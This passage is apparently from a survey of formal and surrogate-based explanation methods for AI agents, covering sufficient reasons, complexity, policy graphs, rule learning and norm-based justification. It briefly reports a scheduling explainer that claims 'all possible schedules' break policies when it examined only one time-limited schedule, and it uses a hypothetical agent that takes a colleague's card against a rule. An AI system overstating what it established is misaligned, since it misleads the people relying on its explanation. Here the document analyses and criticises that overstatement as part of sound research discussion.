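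Bassan and colleagues tested the methods on GridWorld, in which an agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid to reach a target. The agents were very small. Each state had eight inputs: the agent's two coordinates, the target's two coordinates and four obstacle sensors. There were four actions, and each network had two layers of eight neurons. The test included 931 runs of up to 14 steps, with a time limit of three hours per step. These were the results of looking for the smallest explanation:

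| Method | Average time | Average number of inputs | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain each step separately | 4 seconds | 35 | 98.3% |
| Unroll the whole run | 405 seconds | 14 | 29.8% |
| Build up from the first step | 1,396 seconds | 7 | 17.9% |
| Work backwards from contrastive sets | 39 seconds | 7 | 99.7% |

The first method doesn't guarantee a smallest explanation of the run, and its explanations had on average five times as many inputs as the last method's. The averages cover only the runs that each method solved, so the sizes are not strictly comparable. In one eight-step run, five of the 64 inputs were enough to determine the agent's entire path. These five were part of its starting position and one sensor reading at the sixth step.

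The results were similar for TurtleBot, a robot navigation task with nine inputs and three actions, where the networks had two layers of 32 neurons. Working backwards took 267 seconds on average and solved 96.8% of runs, while unrolling solved 27.1%.

Bassan and colleagues also checked whether the highest-scoring inputs from LIME and SHAP formed a sufficient reason, taking as many inputs as the smallest explanation had. For single steps in GridWorld, LIME's inputs were sufficient in 15% of cases and SHAP's in 2%. For runs of six or more steps, neither technique succeeded in either task. The test is severe, because very few sets of the smallest size are sufficient and neither technique was designed to find them, but it shows that the highest-scoring inputs do not, in general, force the decision.

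### Larger networks since 2023

Those figures date from 2023. Most progress since then has been on single decisions, where researchers have reduced the computation needed for verification.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, replace the network with a smaller one by merging neurons that behave alike. For each output, the smaller network returns a range that includes the original network's output. If a set of inputs forces the decision in the smaller network, it provably does so in the original too. The reverse doesn't hold, so the first explanation may be longer than necessary. The method then enlarges the network in stages, and the explanation shrinks until it is minimal for the original.

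FAME, a method developed by Boumazouza and colleagues, drops inputs in batches instead of testing them one at a time. It calculates an upper limit on how much each input could reduce the lead of the winning class, and can safely drop a batch if the combined limits are smaller than the lead. On a network that recognises traffic signs, FAME took 7.4 seconds on a laptop processor and left reasons of 322 pixels on average, compared with 185 seconds and 338 pixels for VeriX+, the best earlier tool. FAME also produced what its developers believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a much deeper type of image classifier, on small colour photographs.

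The pixels outside the reason may change only slightly, by at most 0.05 for handwritten digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, whereas the original definition let them take any value. The explanation therefore guarantees that the network would identify the same sign in a slightly altered picture, but not in every picture that shares those 322 pixels.

An image classifier is also not an agent. Progress on runs of many steps depends on verifying how a policy behaves over time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists several multi-step methods, but they are meant to certify that a policy is safe, not to find the inputs that forced its actions, and some provide only probabilistic guarantees.

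### How hard it is to find a smallest reason

A minimal reason takes one call to the verifier per input. A smallest reason is harder to find, because the question has two layers: is there a small set of inputs such that, for every way of filling in the others, the decision stays the same? Questions of this form are typical of the class Σ₂ᵖ. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, bring together the results for different types of model:

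| Type of model | A minimal reason | A smallest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Neural network | One verifier call per input | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |

Tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, are similarly hard. The result for single trees is more surprising, because people usually regard them as easy to interpret. The coffee agent's rule is a decision tree with only four inputs, so its smallest reasons are easy to find, but those of a tree with hundreds of inputs might not be. Smallest contrastive sets are easier to find than smallest reasons. Finding them takes polynomial time for decision trees and is NP-hard for neural networks.

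These results concern the worst case. Under standard assumptions, Σ₂ᵖ-hardness implies that no method can always find a smallest reason with a polynomial number of verifier calls, but it doesn't prove that the running time has to be exponential.

Neural additive models, which process each input in its own small network and add up the results, avoid this problem. Suppose such a model approves a loan if the total is at least zero, and the total is 6. For each input, a verifier can work out how far the total could fall if that input were free to vary. We can drop inputs as long as their combined losses don't exceed 6. If the losses are 1, 2, 3 and 6, dropping the first three leaves a reason with one input, while dropping the last one first leaves a reason with three. Both reasons are minimal, but only the first is the smallest. We can always find the smallest by dropping the inputs with the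 smallest losses first. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) develops this case and contrasts the two kinds of reason.

The shortcut fails once inputs interact. For example, the coffee agent's decision stays the same if it loses either card but changes if it loses both. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that finding a smallest reason becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again even if each part of the model combines only a small, fixed number of inputs. The problem stays manageable if the interactions form small groups that don't overlap, because the method can then treat each group as one unit. For such models, their method found shorter reasons on average than dropping inputs one at a time on all nine datasets they tried. On a German credit dataset, the smallest reasons included 31% of the inputs on average, compared with 66% when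 the standard algorithm tested inputs in a fixed order.

Arenas and colleagues focus on the language used to ask for explanations. They prove that an earlier query language, FOIL, can't express "this is a smallest reason" even for decision trees. FOIL can compare two sets only when one contains the other, so their own language adds a way to compare sets by size. For decision trees and some types of logical circuit, a program can compute any explanation expressed in the optimising part of the language, including a smallest reason, with a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver. SAT solvers are general-purpose programs for NP-complete problems and often work well in practice.

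### The logic of "why P but not Q?"

A contrastive set shows that the decision could have been different, but not which decision the agent would have made instead. Changing the fact about Ann sends the agent to her office, while changing both cards sends it to the shop. Only the second change is relevant to someone who asks "why the kitchen and not the shop?"

*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) answers questions of the form "Why P and not Q?" with three logical formulas, θ, θ′ and χ. The formula χ is the common ground between the actual situation and an alternative. θ and χ together must be true of the actual situation and imply P and not Q. θ′ and χ together must be possible and imply Q and not P. The total length of the three formulas must be as short as possible, and if there is a tie, the answer with the longest χ is preferred.

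For the kitchen and the shop, this gives:

- χ: Ann is out, and the agent has money.
- θ: It has its own card.
- θ′: It has no card of its own, and no colleague's card is available.

We can read this as "Ann was out and the agent had money in any case; it went to the kitchen because it had its own card, but with neither card it would have gone to the shop." This is a good answer because it explains the kitchen by one card and the shop by the absence of both, avoiding the awkward choice between the two cards that a single list of causes imposes. The colleague's card would do equally well in θ. Money is included because the agent could not have used the shop without it.

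A second version looks for the smallest change to the actual situation, which θ and χ together must describe completely. If Q is just "not P" and the situation is fully specified, the facts that change form a smallest contrastive set. In the coffee example, this version correctly changes both cards, but the shortest formulas with the most common ground put "if the agent has its own card, a colleague's card is also available" into χ. This conditional is true both today and in the imagined situation with no cards, but no one would offer it as part of an explanation. Geibinger and colleagues' own example, about why a classifier labels a bird a pelican and not a seagull, produces a similar clause.

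Their framework also covers questions that compare two actual situations, such as why the agent went to the kitchen today but to Ann's office yesterday. If the two days differed only in where Ann was, a possible answer is that the agent had its own card on both days but Ann was in on only one of them. Finding the shortest answer to this type of question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. They built a prototype using answer set programming, a form of logic programming suited to hard search problems.

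### When a valid reason is too long

A reason consisting of 322 pixels is correct, but nobody could understand it as a list. Images make this easier, because a program can highlight the pixels and show people the shape they form. There is no equivalent picture for an agent that reads dozens of sensors at every step.

Restricting how far the free inputs may change shortens reasons, sometimes too much. If no permitted change affects the decision, the empty set is a sufficient reason. Boumazouza and colleagues excluded such cases from their averages. The empty set is correct under the definition, but it is a poor answer for someone who wants to know why the network recognised a stop sign.

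Reasons that fix exact values can also be needlessly strict. If a robot stopped because an obstacle was 0.4 metres away, it would presumably have stopped at 0.39 too. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) replaces some fixed values with conditions such as x₁ ≥ 3 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1, which cover a region of inputs. The running time of one of its techniques grew faster with network depth than that of VeriX, a tool that finds ordinary sufficient reasons.

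Another way to get shorter reasons is to accept a high probability instead of a guarantee. A set E is a sufficient reason at level δ if fixing it preserves the decision with probability at least δ:

Pr(N(x) = N(v), given that x agrees with v on E) ≥ δ

Suppose the coffee agent's four facts are independent and each is true half the time. When Ann is out, the agent goes to the kitchen unless both cards are missing. Both are missing with probability 1/4, so "Ann was out" is a sufficient reason at level 0.75, and it is probably the explanation most colleagues would want.

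The standard algorithm no longer works reliably when a reason only has to reach a set level. On a day when the agent has forgotten its own card but can use a colleague's, "Ann was out" still has a level of 0.75. Adding the true fact that the agent had no card of its own lowers this to 0.5. An extra fact can therefore make a reason worse, which never happens with guaranteed reasons. Suppose we want a level of 0.7 and test the facts in the order A, K, C, M. The algorithm keeps Ann's absence and the colleague's card, although Ann's absence would have been enough. Bassan, Huang and Katz report that finding a minimal reason of this type is NP-hard even for decision trees. For neural networks, they prove that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a reason within any fixed factor of the smallest size, unless P = NP.

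They also show that the problem is much easier for a policy in general than for a single decision. A global reason is a set of inputs that settles the decision with high probability on average over all situations. If a fixed dataset stands in for the real distribution of inputs, finding a minimal global reason takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network. For the coffee agent, knowing only whether Ann is in gives an average probability of about 0.8, while knowing only whether the agent has its own card gives about 0.4. A global reason is a useful summary of the rule, but it is the same every day, so it doesn't answer a question about today's trip.

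### Situations that never happen

The basic definition considers every combination of inputs, including impossible ones. Suppose Ann always lends the agent her card when she goes out, and this counts as a colleague's card. Her absence then guarantees that the agent goes to the kitchen in every situation that can occur. But the definition also considers the impossible case in which she is out and no card is available, so the reason must include a card as well.

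At worst, the mistake makes a reason too long, because a reason that holds in all combinations also holds in the possible ones. But it can make a contrastive set misleading. "Without the two cards, it would have gone to the shop" describes something that can't happen, so a colleague could not redirect the agent by hiding the cards.

Researchers sometimes speed up the search for sufficient reasons by allowing combinations of values that can't occur. Refaeli and colleagues define a strongly sufficient reason, which must hold even if different parts of the model receive different values for the same input. In their example, two parts of a model share an input. If it is 0, the parts contribute −2 and 3, and if it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 in both cases, so the input doesn't affect the decision. But if the first part receives 0 and the second receives 1, the total is −4, so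 a strongly sufficient reason has to include the input. Strongly sufficient reasons are always valid, and finding a smallest one takes far fewer verifier calls. On most of the nine datasets, however, Refaeli and colleagues found shorter reasons of other kinds.

The transition relation in k-step explanations, by contrast, rules out some of the impossible cases, which is why those explanations are so much shorter. But including a false constraint can invalidate an explanation, whereas leaving out a true one only makes it longer. Under the transition relation in the TurtleBot experiments, each distance reading shifts by exactly one sensor when the robot turns 30 degrees. A real robot turns imprecisely and has noisy sensors, so its actual run may break this rule, in which case the proof does not cover it.

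## Explaining a learned policy through a simpler model

Proofs about a network's own decisions take more and more computation as networks grow and runs get longer. A common alternative is to explain a simpler model, called a surrogate model, in place of the network. Researchers watch the agent act, or feed it situations and record its choices, and then fit a surrogate that people can read or a logic program can handle.

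We can derive exact results from the surrogate, but they may not hold for the agent. Researchers usually check how well the two match by comparing them on a sample.

### Graphs of abstract states

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) summarises a policy as an Abstract Policy Graph. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another. For the coffee agent, the graph might lead from "needs a card" through "holds a card" to "at the machine", which shows what picking up the card leads to.

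The method needs the policy, a record of state transitions, and the value function, which estimates the future reward from each state. It builds the graph in four steps:

1. Group the recorded states by the action the policy takes in them.
2. In each group, measure how much each yes/no feature affects the value.
3. Split the group that has the most important feature into two along that feature, and repeat until no feature's importance exceeds a threshold.
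4. Draw the arrows, using the share of recorded transitions that go from each group to each other group.

The importance of feature f in group c is

I_f(c) = (q₀ − q₁) √(p₀p₁)

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of states in which f is 0 and 1, and q₀ and q₁ are the average values of those states.

Predicting the agent's next few actions is then simple arithmetic on the graph. The prediction is only approximate because it assumes that the next group depends on the current group alone, while states within a group may have different odds of leading to each next group.

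Topin and Veloso tested the method on an invented manufacturing task with 15 items and 32,768 states. It correctly classified features as important or unimportant over 93% of the time when given transitions from 10% of the states, and 98.7% of the time when given transitions from 80%. Its predictions of later actions were consistently correct when the task was deterministic, but gradually worsened the further ahead it predicted when outcomes were random. The graphs also stayed small, with the number of groups growing more slowly than the number of items as the task grew from 32 states to over a billion. However, an exact solver produced these policies, so the results don't show how well the method summarises an erratic neural network.

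These explanations can omit a feature that mattered, as they do for the coffee agent. Six combinations of facts lead to the kitchen, and if kitchen coffee always costs 6, all six have the same value. No feature matters within that group, so the algorithm never splits it. Topin and Veloso take the relevant features from the splits, so the list for this trip would be empty, even though Ann's absence clearly mattered. The algorithm sorts the states by action first, so the splits record only the differences that remain within each group.

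### Intentions as probabilities

Someone outside the company that built an agent may have no access to its policy or value function. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs only observations of what the agent did. A person chooses a vocabulary of simple facts for describing states, and the method counts how often each action and next state followed each description. The person also proposes desires the agent might have. A desire consists of a set of states and an action that would fulfil it there, such as delivering soup when standing at the counter with soup in hand.

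In a BDI agent, an intention is a stored commitment. Here it is a probability:

I_d(s) = Σₚ P(p) · P(a_d | last state of p)

The sum covers every path p from state s to a state where the agent could fulfil d, provided the agent does not fulfil d earlier on the path. P(p) is the probability of the path, and a_d is the action that fulfils d. I_d(s) is therefore the probability, according to the graph, that the agent will fulfil the desire. The person also sets a commitment threshold, and the method attributes an intention only if I_d(s) reaches it.

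The graph can then answer three questions. "What do you intend to do?" returns every desire above the threshold. "How?" returns a path that moves to the most promising next state at each step. "Why did you do a?" returns the expected change in intention:

Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) I_d(s′) − I_d(s)

These values come from exact inference on the graph, but they may not measure what "intention" suggests. If the coffee agent always heads for the kitchen when Ann is out, but the machine is broken on three days in ten, its intention to get kitchen coffee is 0.7. An agent that heads there on only seven days in ten, to a machine that always works, also scores 0.7. Montese acknowledges that the definition mixes what the agent wants with what is feasible, and proposes comparing intention with "potential intention", the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to that end. This is 0.7 for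 the first agent, which already reaches it, and 1 for the second, which could do more to get the coffee.

Another weakness of the answer to "why?" is that the intention before an action already averages over what the agent usually does next. If the coffee agent always picks up a card in this state, its intention is 0.7 both before and after, so picking up the card appears to contribute nothing. The more predictable the agent is, the less this answer can explain its actions. In one example from Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, the reason given for an action was a 0.99 probability of an expected increase in intention of 0.01.

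Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver onion soup, using 1,500 recorded episodes per graph. With a threshold of 0.5, the method attributed an intention to one agent 77% of the time, a measure they call interpretability. The expected probability that the agent would fulfil the intention, which they call reliability, was 91%. In another kitchen layout, interpretability was only 15% for agents that specialised in delivering soup. Both measures come from the graph, so the 91% is the surrogate's estimate and not a result from new runs.

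A more independent test is to use the graph to choose actions in the game and measure the score. For one agent, graphs with the two simplest vocabularies scored nothing, compared with roughly 108 points for the original pair, while graphs with richer vocabularies matched or slightly exceeded the original score. Yet interpretability and reliability barely differed between the vocabularies. A matching score doesn't prove fidelity, since a different policy may score just as well.

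Averages can also hide the decisions that matter most. In another of their examples, an agent earns a reward for driving up at a green light and a penalty for doing so at a red one, and green lights are rare. The agent always goes up at green, always goes left at yellow, and picks randomly among the three directions other than up at red. Of two surrogates, one can recognise only green and the other only red. The second scores better on a standard measure of uncertainty about the agent's actions, but it can't reproduce the one choice that earns the reward because it can't distinguish green from yellow.

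The graphs help people find faults, because they can check the stretches where the agent has no attributed intention. One such stretch lasted about 80 steps, during which the agent was stuck because its partner hadn't passed it a plate. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) applies the method to driving data. In one case, a car brakes instead of following the graph's plan for a lane change, and braking barely increases the intention to change lanes. The car may have had a desire that the analysis didn't include.

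### Rules learned from behaviour

Inductive logic programming searches for logical rules that account for a set of examples. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) use it to describe agents that learned by trial and error. Each recorded step becomes an example containing the facts that held, the action the agent took and the actions it didn't take. A program called ILASP then looks for the shortest set of rules that yields the agent's action in every example. Under one rule, a warehouse robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf due for delivery is at most one cell to the north.

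Anyone can check what follows from such rules. To evaluate them, Veronese and colleagues define four measures:

- **Activation rate:** of the times the agent took an action, the share in which the rules also yield it.
- **Feature coverage:** the share of all conditions in the rules that mention a given feature.
- **Syntactic distance:** 1 minus the share of rule conditions that two rule sets have in common, comparing the complete set of conditions in each rule.
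- **Semantic distance:** 1 minus the number of actions that both rule sets yield in a situation, divided by the number that either yields, averaged over situations.

The activation rate is the only measure that compares the rules with the agent. For two warehouse robots, it rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The learning task requires rules that reproduce every example, but these rules missed at least 70% of the robots' actions. They got better at capturing shelf loading as training went on, but barely improved on movement. Veronese and colleagues attribute the poor results on movement to the fact that different movements can have the same effect, as three left turns and one right turn do.

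When Veronese and colleagues applied the rules to recordings from a larger warehouse, with 80 shelves instead of 32, activation rates fell, but the rate for loading remained fairly high. This helps in deciding which rules to reuse. The semantic distance between the two robots' rules generally shrank during training, which they take as a sign that the robots' policies were becoming more alike. But when both rule sets miss most of the robots' actions, similarity between the rules is only weak evidence that the policies are alike.

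They also changed individual feature values and recalculated the activation rate. The rate fell most when they changed what a robot was carrying or where the shelves were. This shows which features the rules rely on, but finding out which features the robots rely on would require changing the features and letting the robots choose again.

### A rule that fits every observation

Suppose Ben doesn't know the coffee agent's program and has only a log of its trips. On every day in the log, at least one staff card was available. The shortest rules that fit are "if Ann is in, go to her office" and "if Ann is out, go to the kitchen". They match every recorded decision but would be wrong if Ben hid both cards while Ann was out. The agent would then go to the shop if it had money and otherwise wait.

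The sixteen combinations of facts include twelve with a card. On each set, the rules score as follows:

| Measure | Twelve combinations with a card | All sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen trips that the rule yields (activation rate) | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Kitchen predictions that are right | 6 of 6 | 6 of 8 |
| All decisions that the two rules match | 12 of 12 | 14 of 16 |

The activation rate for the kitchen stays perfect even when the test includes cases where the rule fails, because the agent doesn't go to the kitchen in those cases and the measure leaves them out. A rule that always predicted "go to the kitchen" would also score 100% for that action. The error shows up in the second row only if the test data include days without a card.

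A longer log with the same gap wouldn't help. Ben could find the mistake by hiding the cards, or by giving the agent's software an imaginary situation without them. Being able to query an agent is therefore more useful than having many passive observations. If Ben can't query it, he should limit his explanation to "when a card is available and Ann is out, it goes to the kitchen", which is true and doesn't cover other days.

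### Exact trees for policies with memory

If the policy is already available in a finite form, the surrogate can match it exactly. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) does this for agents that can't observe everything and need memory. The coffee agent would need memory if the corridor looked the same on the way to the kitchen and on the way back.

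The method starts with a finite-state controller, which has a small number of memory states. In each state, one table gives the action for every observation, and another determines when to switch memory states. The method replaces every table with a decision tree, splitting the entries until all those in a branch have the same answer. The aim is to reproduce the tables without error, so the method does what would usually count as overfitting in machine learning.

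In one example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze but can see only the walls around it. At places that look alike, it goes left in its first memory state and right in its second. The decision trees show both rules and what makes the mouse switch between them. No tree tests whether the mouse can go up, so that observation doesn't affect its decisions.

Across one set of benchmarks, the trees for switching memory states were on average 13.5 times smaller than the tables, and the trees for actions were 1.7 times smaller. Whether people understand the trees has yet to be measured. Azeem and colleagues use size as a stand-in for understanding, and admit that an intuitive explanation still took manual work. In a task where a rover has to reach a goal before it runs out of fuel, the trees correctly list moves south, east, north and west, but a person had to notice that the rover was going in circles,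 returning to refuel until it happened to reach another fuel station.

The guarantee covers only the step from controller to trees. If someone first extracts the controller from a neural network, any mismatch between the two carries over into the trees.

### Does a surrogate defeat itself?

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that explaining one model through another can't work even in principle. Call the original M₁ and the surrogate M₂. Their argument has two branches:

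- If M₂ doesn't match M₁ completely and faithfully, the relation between them is opaque, so a third model has to explain it. If M₃ is also incomplete, we need M₄, and so on forever. If M₃ is complete, it makes the other models interpretable and the surrogate unnecessary.
- If M₂ does match M₁ completely and faithfully, M₁ is no longer a black box, and the surrogate is again unnecessary.

They compare this to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves.

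The first branch treats an incomplete model as if it were opaque. Ben's two rules are incomplete, but he can read them without a third model. He doesn't know where they go wrong, but he can investigate this by testing them against the agent. The result is a count, such as 14 matches out of 16, and needs no surrogate to explain it. Incomplete models also vary in quality, although the argument's yes-or-no division implies that they are equally bad. A rule set that misses 70% of an agent's actions is a poor guide, while Ben's rules are right whenever a card is available. For a small enough network, a verifier could even prove a limited claim of this kind.

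The second branch assumes that a complete and faithful model is readable. An exact copy of a neural network represents every part of it and performs the same computation, yet it is just as hard to understand. When an exact surrogate is readable, it may indeed make the original unnecessary, as the decision trees do for the controller's tables. That is no contradiction. The method has produced a better version of the policy, and there was no way to get it without doing the translation. (The trees reproduce the policy's choices and not the table lookups behind them, which is enough if the question is what the policy does.)

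So the regress argument fails as a proof, but the concern behind it is reasonable. Afroogh and colleagues cite an explanation that made a criminal-justice model appear to depend on race, when the model probably depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data. Ben's log has the same flaw, because it can't separate the effect of Ann's absence from the effect of the cards. Even if the surrogate's decisions closely matched the original's overall, the person affected couldn't tell from that whether the surrogate had given the right reason in their case.

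Their objection is also narrower than the paradox suggests. They object to explanations meant to win users' trust, but accept that the same tools can help developers find faults. A developer who suspects that a surrogate is wrong can run the agent again, while a user who receives a single explanation usually can't and has to trust that someone else has tested the surrogate in similar situations.

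## Justifying a choice by norms and arguments

An explanation can be faithful without showing whether the decision was acceptable. Suppose a programmer changes the coffee agent so that it picks up whichever staff card is nearer. Its own card is in a drawer across the room, and a colleague's is on the next desk. "I took a colleague's card because it was nearer" is the true explanation, but it doesn't justify what the agent did if staff may not use one another's cards. "The owner had offered the card to anyone who needed it" would justify taking the card, even though the agent never checked for such an offer.

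Hulstijn and van der Torre (2023) note in *What should I do and why?* that people affected by a decision can demand either kind of answer, and that the demand is more pressing when the decision rests on law or on social or ethical norms.

The difference comes from two meanings of "reason" that *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) takes from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone relied on, and it may be false. For example, people eat spinach for its iron, although spinach is not a good source of iron. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an act. The card's nearness was the agent's motivating reason. It is also a weak normative reason, because taking the nearer card saves time, but that hardly outweighs a rule against using other people's cards.

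Not all researchers use "justification" in this sense. Čyras and colleagues record an older use from expert systems, where it meant the rationale behind each step of the program's reasoning. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues require a justification to show why no other decision would have been possible. This requirement is too strict for many ordinary choices. If the rules allow either card, the agent can justify taking one without showing that the other was ruled out.

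### Norms as rules

A norm may be an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. If somebody writes an agent's norms in logic, a program can work out which applied on a given occasion, and the justification for the agent's choice can cite those that ruled options in or out.

Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent, in *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems*, define exactly when norms and facts explain a conclusion. A part Γ of a collection K of norms and facts minimally explains a conclusion if Γ entails it and no other part of K that follows from Γ also entails it. In one example, drivers must use their lights in bad weather, must use them in darkness, and must pay a toll on federal highways. The first two rules explain why lights are compulsory in bad weather or darkness, and the minimality condition excludes the toll rule. Similarly, "staff may not use other people's cards" and "this card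 is a colleague's" explain why the coffee agent must leave the card alone. If there are several minimal explanations, the complete explanation joins them with "or", which Halpern and Pearl's causal definition does not allow.

That account explains why a norm holds, whereas Merhout and Inclezan's *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (July 2026) uses norms to explain what an agent did. Their agent schedules hospital nurses. They wrote it in answer set programming, a logic language in which a programmer describes a problem with rules and a solver looks for answer sets. An answer set is a consistent set of conclusions that satisfies every rule and contains only what the rules support. One rule lets the agent choose whether to assign each nurse to each shift on each day, and another prevents it from giving a nurse two shifts on the same day. Each answer set is a possible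 schedule.

The norms, or policies, are in a language called AOPL, which has separate forms for authorisations and obligations. Policies about the card might look like this:

- **d1:** normally, the agent is not permitted to take a colleague's card.
- **d2:** normally, the agent is permitted to take a colleague's card if the owner has offered it.
- **prefer(d2, d1):** if both apply, d2 takes priority.

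"Normally" marks a policy that allows exceptions. A schedule can break such a policy but receives a penalty for it, and the solver searches for a schedule with as little penalty as possible. The hospital has twenty policies, eighteen of them about individual nurses' preferences. The penalty is 3 points for ignoring a preference or splitting a nurse's two weekly days off. For understaffing a shift, it is 5 points plus the number of missing nurses, so having one nurse on a night shift that needs three adds 7 points.

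The user fills in a template that asks why a particular nurse was, or was not, given a particular shift on a particular date. The program then takes four steps:

1. It turns the question into a constraint that forces the opposite assignment.
2. It runs the solver again with this constraint.
3. It collects the policies that the new schedule breaks.
4. It reports them in English as the reasons for the original assignment.

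This resembles how Krarup and colleagues force a planner to produce an alternative plan, but the answer lists broken rules instead of an extra cost. One test question was why Zelda had Saturday, 3 February 2024 off. When the program barred her from having that day off, the new schedule broke the policy that her days off should start on a Saturday. This answer is sound because no schedule could satisfy both the policy and the constraint.

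Another question was why Howard did not have the day shift on 8 February. The solver did not finish its search within five seconds, so the program stopped it and used the latest schedule it had found, in which Yanni had to work a night shift although she prefers days. The program still outputs an explanation that "all possible schedules" would violate policies, which it has not established. There may be a schedule that gives Howard the day shift and violates no policy. The accompanying note covers only the possibility that other schedules might violate different policies. Merhout and Inclezan defend the time limit as a realistic picture of what a manager would do when the search stalls. The limit is a reasonable way to get an answer, but the explanation should refer to "the best schedule found" instead of "all possible schedules".

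Twelve people read both explanations. Nine said each made sense at first reading. Three wanted more information about Zelda, and five wanted more about Howard. The survey was about comprehension, so it couldn't show whether anyone noticed the unsupported claim.

If the coffee agent chose its card in this way, with a penalty for breaking d1, it would take its own card unless the owner of the other had offered it. When asked why, it could cite d1, which would be both a justification and a faithful explanation because the penalty influenced the choice. For the nearest-card agent, the method gives no justification for its choice, because forcing it to take its own card breaks no policy.

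The penalties themselves also need justifying. A solver that minimises the total penalty will leave a shift one nurse short, for a penalty of 6, rather than ignore three preferences, for a penalty of 9. An explanation that lists the three preferences would be accurate, but a hospital might still find the decision unacceptable. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) makes a distinction that applies here. We explain why an act was right overall by citing the reasons for and against it, but we need a substantive moral theory to explain why something counts as a reason at all. People with very different theories may agree about the act. Formal frameworks explain decisions by citing reasons, and they assume what counts as a reason.

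### Arguments that attack one another

Another approach treats the reasons for and against an act as arguments. An argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation that specifies which argument attacks which. For the colleague's card, suppose there are three:

- **Near:** the agent should take this card, because it is nearer.
- **Rule:** the agent should not take it, because staff may not use other people's cards.
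- **Offer:** the rule does not apply to this card, because its owner has offered it to everyone.

Rule attacks Near, and Offer attacks Rule. *Towards Deontic Explanations Through Dialogue*, by van Berkel and Straßer, sets out the standard definitions. A set of arguments is conflict-free if none of its members attacks another member or itself. It defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. A set that is conflict-free and defends all its members is admissible, which is the basic sense of "acceptable".

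| Set | Conflict-free? | Defends all its members? | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Yes | No, Rule attacks Near | No |
| Rule | Yes | No, Offer attacks Rule | No |
| Offer | Yes | Yes, nothing attacks Offer | Yes |
| Near and Offer | Yes | Yes, Offer attacks Rule | Yes |
| Near and Rule | No | No | No |

A preferred set is an admissible set that we can't enlarge without losing admissibility. The only one in this example is "Near and Offer". The grounded set is the most cautious choice. To build it, we start with the arguments that nothing attacks, add those they defend, and repeat until there is nothing to add. This gives Offer in the first round and Near in the second, so the grounded and preferred sets are the same here.

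The agent justifies its choice by defending the winning argument: "The card was nearer, and the rule against using other people's cards did not apply, because the owner had offered it." Anyone who has the arguments and attacks can check this justification. If the owner made no offer, Offer must be removed, and Rule then defeats Near.

The result depends on having all the relevant arguments. If the owner withdrew the offer this morning, that fact adds a fourth argument, which attacks Offer and reinstates Rule. In a different line of work, *Stable Normative Explanations*, by Governatori and colleagues, uses a logic that handles exceptions. Its aim, as Ciabattoni and colleagues describe it, is an explanation that stays valid when new facts come in. "The owner had offered the card" is not stable in this sense, but "the owner had offered it and had not withdrawn the offer" is, provided there are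 no other exceptions.

Arguments can also determine whether a norm applies. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes stakeholders who each contribute arguments about a norm, such as a ban on stopping on the road. One stakeholder argues that taxis are exempt because they have to let passengers in and out, then limits the exemption to taxis in service. An agent violates the norm if it does not comply and no argument has defeated the norm.

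A plain argumentation framework, which represents only attacks between arguments, doesn't distinguish a rule that doesn't apply from a rule that is outweighed, though the difference matters to people. If the owner offered the card, the rule doesn't apply, and the agent has nothing to apologize for. If there was no offer, but a colleague was trapped behind a door that the card would open, the emergency outweighs the rule. The agent should then take the card, but it should also tell the owner. The framework represents both cases the same way, with one argument successfully attacking Rule. Knoks and Slavkovik make the corresponding point about someone who breaks a dinner promise to save a drowning child. The promise remains a reason, which explains why an apology is due.

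### Arguments about plans

Several papers use arguments to explain plans. *Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning* (2020) supplies templates for arguments about an action, a state, a goal or a whole plan, each with critical questions that a user can ask to challenge its premises. The template for an action starts from the premise that the action's precondition holds in the current state. For the coffee agent, the argument would be that it has a card and can therefore use the machine, and the user could question whether it has a card. *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (2021) uses similar templates to let a user ask for a summary of a plan and then question its parts. *Argument based plan explanation* describes a prototype for non-technical users that generates arguments from the rules of the domain, uses a dialogue to determine which ones withstand challenge, and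 adds ordinary language and pictures.

These arguments show that a plan works. They would also support the nearest-card agent's plan, since a colleague's card does operate the machine. To justify a plan in the sense that matters here, the arguments must also include norms. *Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals and Norms* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2019) identifies conflicts among goals, among norms, and between goals and norms. It represents the properties of the best plans as arguments and the conflicts as attacks, then uses both to show why a plan is justified.

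### Giving the reasons in favour

Winikoff explains an action by the agent's goals, which gives reasons of a kind, but the goals may be bad ones. Baum and colleagues want systems to report which considerations they counted for or against a decision, so that a person can compare these with the facts.

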